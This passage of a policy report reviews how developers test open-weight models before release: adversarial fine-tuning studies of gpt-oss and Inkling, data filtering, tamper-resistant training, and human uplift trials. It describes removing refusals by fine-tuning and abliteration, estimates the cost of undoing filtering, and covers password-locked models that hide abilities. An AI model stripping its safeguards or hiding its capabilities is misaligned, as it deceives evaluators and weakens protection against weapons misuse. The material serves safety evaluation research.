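METR's review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea, or whether someone with more resources than the assumed attacker could make the model dangerous. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication. METR removed one reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

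### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

A more recent example involves a model much closer to 10^25 operations. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives it 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token, and Thinking Machines Lab reports pre-training it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The 6ND estimate is then

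6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just above the European threshold, though the margin of error is larger than the difference.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence behind the decision to publish Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. The company tested the models' dangerous knowledge, their ability to apply it, and their responses to harmful requests, including requests in images and audio. It gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. It also ran a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities.

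The outside organisations each tested something different. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage by the model itself. Only FAR.AI's work bears directly on whether the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

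The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It assessed marginal risk because Inkling was not among the most capable models at its release. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use, because it did not regard a lack of new capability as enough to rule out added risk.

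The general benchmarks in the model card make the conclusion plausible for cyberattacks, because attackers already had a better open-weight model for computer work, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, Inkling scored 54.3% and GLM-5.2 62.1%.

There is much less public evidence for the fine-tuning study itself, so readers have to rely on the company's account of what fine-tuning did to Inkling. The model card mentions tests of versions with their refusals suppressed but gives no scores for them or for any dangerous capability. Its safety scores are for the published version. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a test of responses to dangerous requests, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 71.3% for GLM-5.2 and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

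Outsiders can see the budget OpenAI assumed in its gpt-oss experiments, the kinds of training, the tests and the expert scores, so they can dispute its conclusion. A developer of another model could reuse much of that method. The Inkling model card shows that Thinking Machines tested modified versions of the model, but not how close those versions came to a dangerous level.

### Other developers

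Casper and colleagues looked for leading open-weight models whose developers reported adversarial fine-tuning before release and found only gpt-oss. There is now at least one more, Inkling.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers cybersecurity, chemistry and biology tests of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming, but leaves out malicious fine-tuning. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It plans to include fine-tuning in future evaluations.

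That assumption is hard to defend for an open-weight model, because one skilled person can remove the refusals and publish the modified copy. Attackers can then use that copy without being experts themselves.

Meta's results show how refusals can distort test scores without this step. Meta compared Code World Model with three other open-weight models on the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, allowing ten attempts at each. Code World Model solved 10, gpt-oss-120b 11, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder 10 and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick 7. But gpt-oss sometimes described a general strategy instead of carrying it out. Meta considers this a possible "soft refusal" and thinks it may have contributed to the model's score of zero on the hardest challenges. The scores therefore depend on how readily a model complies as well as on its skill, and the ranking might change if Meta trained all four models to comply.

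Meta's conclusion that the release added little risk may still be correct. None of the four models fully broke into any of ten practice machines, even though the evaluators supplied the answer to any step a model failed. But Meta compared the models as published, while an attacker would compare them after modification.

Outsiders can run the missing fine-tuning experiment once the weights are public. Anthropic ran part of it by testing an abliterated GLM-5.3, but too late to inform Z.ai's decision to release the weights.

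### Can fine-tuning find a hidden ability?

When a fine-tuned model fails a test, the model may lack the ability being tested, or the training may have failed to bring it out. Nobody knows which is true of an ordinary model, so researchers have deliberately hidden abilities in models and then checked whether various methods could recover them.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform a task well when the prompt contained a secret password and to imitate a weaker model when it did not. Such a model looks incapable to an evaluator without the password, but the researchers know how well it can perform.

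"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" describes experiments on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good worked examples was often enough to recover the full ability without the password. It could even recover other hidden abilities, including some behind different passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked too when the evaluator could score answers but had no examples. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good examples, which matters most if a model can do something that no available expert can demonstrate.

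A handful of solutions is too few to teach a model a difficult skill from scratch, so a sudden improvement after so little training indicates that the model already had the skill. Similarly, on the long-form biology questions in the gpt-oss study, removing refusals revealed knowledge the model already had.

In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden ability harder to reach. They used password training on some models and built others whose internal processing broke down on the relevant task unless the password was present. On multiple-choice questions, carefully written prompts recovered the ability from both kinds of model. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the second kind. They concluded that evaluators should use fine-tuning whenever they can.

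These results support including fine-tuning in a release test. They also cast doubt on tests that rely on prompts alone, particularly for tasks such as programming, where a model has to produce something rather than choose an answer. But a deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to recover than one that a model has never had reason to use. The experiments don't show how much new skill an attacker could teach a model, because the researchers chose abilities that the models already had.

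Che and colleagues, also in 2025, compared five attacks that change only the prompt with six tampering attacks, which change the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it. They tested these attacks on models from which other researchers had tried to remove harmful knowledge. Fine-tuning could undo leading removal methods within 16 steps. The success rate of tampering attacks on a model also helped predict the success rate of new prompt-based attacks, and was usually higher.

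The second finding means that developers can also use a tampering test to assess the risk from attackers who never touch the weights. If fine-tuning fails to bring out a harmful ability, a clever prompt will probably fail too. But a model that withstands every known jailbreak may still show the ability after a few minutes of training. Casper and colleagues cite all three studies among their evidence that modifications can bring out harmful behaviour or capabilities even in models that seem relatively safe as published.

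### Why the worst case may be worse

A developer such as OpenAI has advantages over most attackers. Its researchers know the model, use better training software than the public has, and can work without hiding. With the same budget, they could probably make the model more capable of harm than a criminal group could. In this respect, the gpt-oss study may overestimate the danger.

Attackers have more time than a developer, and there are more of them. A developer tests for weeks before release, while copies of the weights may remain in use for years. Many groups can try different ideas, and if one succeeds and shares its version, the others can use it. Some may also have more money than OpenAI assumed. A state could spend far more than a few million dollars, though it would also have less need of somebody else's model.

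Training data limited the gpt-oss study in both biology and hacking, and Wallace and colleagues describe their data as small and incomplete. The hacking challenges included plenty of cryptography but no previously unknown flaws in real software. In biology, they used only reinforcement learning, which is better at improving reasoning than at adding facts. They acknowledge that further pre-training on biological documents, including those OpenAI had filtered out, might add more knowledge. How much filtered knowledge such training restores is a separate question about tamper resistance.

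Better tools will also appear after release. The gpt-oss researchers gave the model simple software with a terminal and a browser. They cite work in which letting a model delegate parts of a task to copies of itself improved performance on cyberattacks. An attacker can add such a tool to old weights at any time. Many attackers would switch to a newer, stronger open-weight model instead, so later improvements to an old model matter most when releases slow down or the newer models have better protection.

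The tests also only partly reflect the real activity. In biology, OpenAI measured whether the model could answer questions and spot mistakes in written procedures. A person who follows its advice would still need materials, equipment and manual skill, and the model can't look at a photograph of a failed experiment because it handles only text. A high score could therefore overstate how much the model helps. The tests don't measure whether it gives simple explanations and encouragement to continue, so if a novice mainly needs those, a low score could understate its help.

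In cybersecurity, the researchers treat poor performance on simple simulated networks as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to attack on its own, but they don't treat good performance as proof of High capability. The inference from poor performance is reasonable for autonomous attacks, but less so for attacks in which a skilled person works with the model.

Finally, outsiders can't fully repeat the study. OpenAI withheld the fine-tuned weights, some of the data and the training details, with good reason, since a complete description would tell an attacker how to do the same. Other researchers can fine-tune the public version of gpt-oss with their own data. If their version did better than OpenAI's, it would show that OpenAI had underestimated the risk. If it did worse, nobody could tell whether the data, the software or the researchers' skill was responsible.

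Independent review under a confidentiality agreement is a partial remedy. METR saw descriptions of the data and suggested changes that improved the tests. It did not repeat the training, so it could check whether the method was sensible but not whether another team would get the same result. A second team would provide better evidence if it had secure access to the data and enough processors to repeat the training.

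### What a stopping rule would need

A worst-case experiment can influence a release only if some result would lead the developer to withhold the weights. OpenAI's framework allows a "holistic" judgement that also accounts for threat models and available safeguards. This flexibility is useful when a test turns out to be faulty, as ProtocolQA did, but it also makes it easier for the company to justify a release it already wants.

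A firmer rule would name the tests and set a danger threshold for each before anyone sees the results. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish these thresholds and keep them the same across models. Since new tests keep appearing, it suggests as a compromise that developers update the thresholds and share them with the public or reviewers before each evaluation.

The rule also has to account for chance. TroubleshootingBench has 52 questions, and OpenAI's indicative threshold is 36.4%. If the questions are treated as a random sample of similar questions, a fine-tuned model that answers 28% correctly has a 95% interval of about 16% to 40%, so its true performance could be on either side of the threshold. The whole interval would fall below 36.4% only if the model scored about 24% or lower. The threshold is also uncertain, because it comes from only 12 experts and depends mostly on the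 scores of the third- and fourth-best.

A cautious developer could therefore withhold the weights if

s + e + m ≥ T

where s is the measured score, e the margin of error, m an allowance for what attackers might add later and T the threshold. In the TroubleshootingBench example, s is 28 and e is 12, so the total already exceeds T at 36.4 with no allowance for later improvement. The hard part is choosing m. In the gpt-oss study, the extra methods added at most four points in cybersecurity, but that figure covers only methods that OpenAI tried in 2025. A developer could base a better allowance on how much outsiders have improved its earlier open-weight models since their release.

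The developer also needs a rule for when to stop training the test copy, since it could otherwise stop as soon as the score looked acceptable. It could commit to a minimum training budget and continue until further training no longer raises the score on tasks the model has not practised. A plateau shows only that one method has stopped producing gains, so the developer should try at least one substantially different method before treating the score as the model's maximum. The developer can stop early if the model passes the threshold for dangerous capability, because the experiment has then shown that fine-tuning can produce that capability.

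The rule should also state what happens when the result is unclear. Thinking Machines Lab proposes intermediate steps such as monitored access or fine-tuning on the company's own servers, with wider access only when the evidence supports it. With these options, a developer whose model scores 28%, with an interval that crosses the threshold, can keep the weights private while it runs more questions and still let customers use the model.

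## Data filtering and tamper resistance under fine-tuning

A developer may argue that a model is safe to publish because it never learned the dangerous material, or because it is hard to train on that material later. Developers try to achieve the first by filtering hazardous text out of the training data, and the second by adding a training stage meant to make later changes to the model fail.

A low score on hazardous questions doesn't establish that data filtering worked or that the model resists tampering, because a model that refuses, or is weak at everything, also scores low. The best evidence comes from comparing the protected model with one trained the same way but without the protection. Evaluators then fine-tune the protected model on the missing material and record how much training it needs to match the unprotected model. They also have to check that the protected model is still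 good at harmless work.

### How a developer filters training data

Filtering takes place before pre-training, when the developer has far too many documents for people to read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a cheap method for text related to biological threats:

1. The researchers used a language model to extract a list of technical terms from about 24,000 relevant scientific documents.
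2. A program searched every document in the training data for those terms. About 92% of the documents passed this check and needed no further review.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each was to be hazardous. The researchers removed those above a set threshold.
4. They repeated a little of the remaining text, so that the filtered model trained on as many tokens as its unfiltered twin.

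The classifier required less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, and filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100s.

The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keyword search flagged. It removed 8.4% of the pre-training documents, many of them harmless. In a later phase of training, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the keyword search had flagged.

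Anthropic has run a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering cut above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved useful abilities. If guessing gives 25% and the unfiltered model scores 55%, this would lower the score to about 45%, leaving the model with much of the harmful knowledge.

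### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Training each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, which is about 1/440 of 10^25 FLOP.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they removed questions whose answers models could guess without reading the question. They also made a harder version in which the model has to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Their general knowledge did not decline.

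The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology text related to threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected only by later training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text also quickly undid the protection from later training, but did not restore the knowledge that had been filtered out.

The attack still took only about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats the 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance and puts the cost at under $100 for someone who already has the text.

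Getting the training text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues used a research dataset that cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests. They suggest that good data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, particularly if the material has to be truly hazardous. Nobody has measured how the effort spent on such data relates to the harm a model can do after training on it.

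Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An attacker who has the right documents, or a search tool that finds them, could therefore still use the model to interpret them. The researchers point out that a person with such a tool could read the documents without the model, which limits the uplift. But a novice who can't follow a technical paper might still gain a lot from a model's explanation.

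The researchers found that circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, stopped models from using the supplied abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no defence they tested worked when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They also tried training models on false information about biological threats, in addition to filtering out accurate information, but this added almost no protection.

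### Why gpt-oss gave a different result

OpenAI filtered the pre-training data for gpt-oss with tools it had built for GPT-4o, particularly to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing, then compared them. o4-mini is a closed model with similar general ability, and OpenAI had not cut its biology data in the same way. They expected the cut to lower gpt-oss's biology scores, but it did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

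This result is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. The comparison tests only the halving of the biology data, the one filtering difference that Wallace and colleagues report between the two models. The remaining half may be enough to learn from, because a large model may need to see a fact only a few times. The two models also differed in other ways, so o4-mini is a poor substitute for an unfiltered version of the other model.

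Casper and colleagues suspect that how well filtering works depends on how developers do it. They find precise comparisons difficult because model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed. An outsider who reads in a model card that OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss therefore learns very little about what knowledge the model contains.

Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that an attacker who trained gpt-oss further on biology documents might not quickly gain much. They did not test this by putting the filtered documents back into the training data.

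### Filtering in biological models

AISI and its partners, including researchers at Oxford, made a better-controlled comparison using protein language models. These models learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, and scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Their broadest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, which together made up 4.8% of the entries.

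Filtering reduced the gains from model size on viral proteins but had little effect on other proteins. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved by 0.196 in rank correlation with laboratory measurements (1 is perfect agreement), while a filtered model's improved by only 0.071. For other proteins, both improved by about 0.23.

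But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the filtered models' performance with little compute. The table gives the compute needed to match the unfiltered counterpart at predicting hidden parts of sequences from viruses that infect bacteria and from unclassified viruses. The last column is an estimate that uses 6ND for the original training compute.

| Parameters | Recovery compute (FLOP) | Cost at $4 per GPU-hour | Share of original training |
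|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 2.9–4.4 × 10^17 | about $1 | 0.10–0.16% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 × 10^18 | about $15 | 0.33–0.37% |
| 3 billion | 1.4–2.4 × 10^19 | $47–79 | 0.25–0.42% |

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not durable against someone with modest computing power and the relevant data. O'Brien and colleagues describe the burden of collecting text, but an attacker would not face it in this field because most of the data are public. The study used one type of model and a single training run for each version, and its tests measure skill with viral proteins, which is only indirect evidence of the ability to cause harm.

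Experiments on Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA sequences, support the same conclusion. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and other organisms with complex cells out of the training data. Wei, Siegel and Henderson's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that 50 steps of fine-tuning on related viruses brought back the targeted ability in less than an hour on one H100. Black, Hanke and colleagues also tested the filter by fine-tuning in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025). Neither group had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows what share of the lost ability came back.

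The skill needed to undo data filtering is also falling. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how someone with no expertise in biology used an AI coding assistant to undo Evo 2's filtering in a weekend. GovAI judges the resulting risk to be low because other public biological models already outperform Evo 2.

### From small models to 10^25 operations

The largest protein model took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP to train, less than a thousandth of 10^25. Of these text models, only gpt-oss comes near 10^25, with about 30% of that compute, and its test of filtering is the least informative.

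Experiments on small models suggest that filtering removes more ability as models grow, because unfiltered models improve faster with size than filtered ones. Maiwald and colleagues found this in protein models. They cite two studies that found it in text models, by Rathi and Radford up to 1.8 billion parameters and by Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion.

It is less clear how the amount of fine-tuning needed to close the gap grows with model size. Larger models learn more from each step of fine-tuning, but they also have more to recover. In the protein study, the wider gap outweighed the faster learning, and the share of the original training tokens needed for recovery rose with model size, which contradicts what Rathi and Radford found.

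Three crude assumptions give rough estimates of the possible cost for a model with 100 billion active parameters and 10^25 FLOP of training. The calculations use the same processor speed and rental prices ($2 and $3.92 an hour) as the earlier estimates of fine-tuning costs.

| Assumption | Recovery compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of tokens as in the Deep Ignorance attack | 1.8 × 10^20 | 130 | $250–500 |
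| Same share of training compute as in the Deep Ignorance attack | 5.5 × 10^21 | 3,900 | $7,700–15,000 |
| Protein-model trend continues | 0.8–4.2 × 10^21 | 560–2,900 | $1,100–11,500 |

Using the protein trend here means extrapolating it across a 33-fold increase in size and from proteins to text, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Maiwald and colleagues think the compute needed for fine-tuning could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. All of these estimates are below the 10^22 FLOP that a small company could afford, which suggests that the compute needed would have to grow considerably faster than it has so far to become such an obstacle. The estimates exclude failed attempts and the work of finding the data.

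Larger training sets also make filtering harder. If 0.1% of a 30-trillion-token corpus is hazardous, a filter that catches 99% of those 30 billion tokens still leaves 300 million, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. The remaining hazardous text would be spread thinly through the corpus, but a larger model may learn more from each example. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering. The developer may not find out that the filter was too weak until the end of a training run that cost millions of dollars.

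### Training a model to resist change

Developers use unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge a model already has. They typically train the model to do badly on hazardous text and well on everything else. Tampering tests by Che and colleagues showed that a little fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back.

Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent that recovery. In the method known as TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model, measures how harmful the attacked copy is, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will achieve less. In simplified form, the training minimises

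L(θ) = H(θ_A) + λR(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, θ_A for the weights after simulated attack A, H for the harmfulness of the attacked copy, R for the loss of ordinary ability and λ for the importance of keeping that ability. The weakness is in the choice of A. The developer can only simulate a limited set of attacks during training, and an attacker can use a different one.

The 2024 paper called TAR the first method to prove robust under the tests its researchers considered. O'Brien et al. cite two later evaluations, by Qi et al. and Che et al., in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that fine-tuning on dozens of examples can undo current methods of this kind in minutes.

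Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM against abliteration, which involves no fine-tuning. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. Abliteration raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance with one set of harmful requests from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR.

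Those results count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. When the researchers chose a single variant in advance, compliance was 58% with SEAM and 6% with TAR. An evaluator who tried only that variant would have concluded that TAR was effective, even though a quarter of the requests were answered when all 96 were tried. Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the training, which reduced the attacks' success by 10% to 20%. This helps against the known attack but is little evidence of resistance to new ones.

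Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether developers will ever achieve tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues go further, saying that an attacker with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. A developer can at best hope to show that this would take a lot of both.

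### The recovery-cost curve

The useful indicator is therefore a curve of how much capability an attacker recovers for a given amount of fine-tuning data and compute. A claim such as "resists 10,000 steps" gives one point on that curve. The share recovered is

r = (s − s_p) ÷ (s_u − s_p)

where s is the score after fine-tuning, s_p the protected model's score before it and s_u the score of the unprotected twin.

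Consider a hypothetical filtered model that scores 30% on a test of hazardous knowledge, while its twin scores 70%. The developer has decided that 50% would be dangerous. Suppose that fine-tuning with C operations raises the score to

s = 30 + 40m × (1 − e^(−C ÷ C₀))

where C₀ is 3 × 10^21 and m is the share of the gap that the attacker's data could ever close. An attacker with plenty of good data has an m of 1. One with a small or poor collection might have an m of 0.4.

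| Fine-tuning compute (FLOP) | Rental cost at $2 an hour | Score with plenty of data | Score with little data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | $140 | 31% | 31% |
| 10^21 | $1,400 | 41% | 35% |
| 10^22 | $14,000 | 69% | 45% |
| 10^23 | $140,000 | 70% | 46% |

A developer who stopped testing at 10^21 operations would find a score of 41% and could truthfully report that the model had stayed below the danger level. But the score passes 50% at about 2.1 × 10^21 operations, which cost roughly $2,900, and at 10^22 an attacker with good data reaches 69%, almost the full capability of the unfiltered twin. A test at 10^20 would be even more misleading, because the score has hardly moved by then and the filter's effect looks permanent.

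The attacker with little data never reaches 50%, whatever the budget. The protection then depends on the data staying scarce, an assumption the developer has to defend separately. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 10^22 operations is enough to train on 17 billion tokens. The Deep Ignorance attack used a collection of about 150 million tokens. An attacker with only that much data would have to repeat it more than a hundred times to use all 10^22 operations, and the model would presumably learn less from each repeat.

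An attacker may also not need the exact material that the developer removed. Evo 2 generalised from related viruses. In the protein study, fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory results for only non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training.

An average across subjects can hide a dangerous subject on which the model recovers with less compute. The 650-million-parameter protein model needed 4.1 to 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP to recover on viruses that infect bacteria and on unclassified viruses, but only 1.2 to 1.7 × 10^18 on the group that includes the pathogens of greatest concern. A developer should therefore draw a separate curve for each dangerous subject, showing the best score at each budget from any method tried, including methods other than fine-tuning and tests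 in which the model can consult documents.

The developer also has to choose the largest attack budget to test. For its gpt-oss experiments, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million, far more than it takes to defeat the hypothetical filter. A curve that ends at a few hundred dollars provides no evidence about what such an attacker could do.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

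Filtering works best on knowledge that is precise, rare in the training data and seldom needed for anything else. O'Brien and colleagues think this is why it can suppress specialised biology knowledge but has done poorly against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. Neither behaviour depends on particular facts. Even within biology, Casper and colleagues think the evidence better supports filtering a whole scientific field than a niche topic, but removing a whole field harms legitimate users more.

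Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skills. Writing an exploit requires reading unfamiliar code, working out why a program crashes and using a command line, all of which software developers need models to do well. A description of a security flaw is also useful both to defenders trying to fix it and to attackers trying to exploit it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether data filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work.

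Filtering only hacking texts out of the training data would leave most of the relevant skill in place. The failures of gpt-oss at cyber tasks came mostly from general weaknesses, which developers are working hard to fix for commercial reasons.

Scarce data would also hold back an attacker less in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model can practise on tasks that a computer scores, without the documents the developer removed. A developer who publishes a model that is strong at programming therefore needs to measure a recovery curve on cyber tasks, even if its biology filter has held up well, and to include trial-and-error practice among the methods tested.

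## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Benchmarks, fine-tuning experiments and recovery curves measure how a model performs more or less alone. A human attacker using a model still has to think of the right question, notice when an answer is wrong and then do the work. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers measure it directly by running trials with human participants.

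### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Both groups attempt the same task, which stands in for part of an attack, and ideally the graders do not know who was in which group. People who choose to use a model may also be more skilled or more determined, but in a large enough trial, random assignment spreads such differences evenly between the groups.

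If a share p₀ of the internet group succeeds and a share p₁ of the model group, then

absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀

risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

A model that raises the success rate from 1% to 2% has the same risk ratio as one that raises it from 30% to 60%, but the absolute uplift is 1 percentage point for the first and 30 for the second.

A trial that measures how much a model helps people comes closer to misuse than a benchmark does, because participants have to work out what to ask, whereas benchmark questions are written by experts who already know which facts matter. The trial also includes a group with internet access but no model. This gives it a baseline that a benchmark lacks, so anything people could have achieved with a search engine does not count as uplift.

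### Meta's trials of Llama 3.1 405B

Meta ran two uplift trials on Llama 3.1 405B before publishing it in July 2024. Such trials are rare for open-weight models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial on cyberattacks. Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half specialists in offensive security and half technical staff without that background. Each spent an hour on a simulated attack using only the internet, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers counted how many phases of each attack a person completed, such as finding a weakness or exploiting it.

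| Group | Change in phases completed with the model | Change in time per phase |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | about 9 minutes less |
| Experts | 6% fewer | under 2 minutes less |

Neither change in phases completed was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

The trial was a weak test because everyone did the unaided hour first and may have applied what they learned to the second hour, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. Some participants had meetings during the second hour or let the model finish long answers for the observers' benefit, which would make it look less helpful. Wan and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say the study could detect only large effects.

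The other trial, on chemical and biological weapons, had a proper control group. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams used only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 models with web search, tools for running code and a collection of hundreds of relevant papers. Specialists graded the written plans for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success.

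Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or in separate analyses of the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models and of the chemical and biological scenarios. After discussing the results with outside specialists, it judged there to be a low risk that releasing the models would make chemical or biological attacks more likely.

Outsiders can't tell how much this result should have reassured Meta. The company describes the method but does not give the number of teams or their scores. It says a preliminary study confirmed that the sample was large enough, but does not say how large an effect the trial could have detected. "No significant uplift" could therefore mean that the models hardly helped, or that they did help but the trial was too small to show it. Neither paper reports giving participants a version of the model fine-tuned for the task, although anyone could make one after the release.

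### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of practical laboratory work ran in the summer of 2025, about a year after the release of Llama 3.1. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

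The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the model group, which could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. The researchers registered the main measure of success in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

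The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the model group completed it (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the model making novices anywhere from much less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

Other measures were more favourable to the models:

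- The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, just short of statistical significance.
- Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was larger (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and significant.
- The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group completed 21 of them.

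Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main measure by coincidence.) The estimated probability of any positive effect was about 86%. This is a sensible way to use sparse data, but they chose the analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than one fixed in advance.

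### Effects the trial could have missed

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, five in the internet group and four in the model group. Two more completions would have put the model group ahead, at 7.8%. For a statistically significant result, the model group would have needed 13 completions, or 17% of the group, which is more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

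Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues calculated the power to detect a doubling and a tripling of the odds of success. The table shows these effects as completion rates.

| True rate with the internet | True rate with a model | Chance that the trial detects the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 12.3% | 36% |
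| 6.6% | 17.4% | 73% |
| 18.8% (assumed when planning) | 40.4% (assumed when planning) | about 90% |

If models really raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, a trial of this size would miss the effect nearly two-thirds of the time. Even modest help at each stage could produce an effect that large. For example, if a model raises the chance of success at each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 12.5%.

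The trial had too little power because the researchers expected far more people to finish. So did the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed, who predicted 12% with the internet and 27% with models. A standard approximation gives the number of people that a trial needs in each group:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate the researchers will accept, and z₂ on the power they want. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 8.6. With the rates assumed in planning, n is 72, close to the researchers' target of roughly 75. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would have required an n of about 350, or about 700 people in total.

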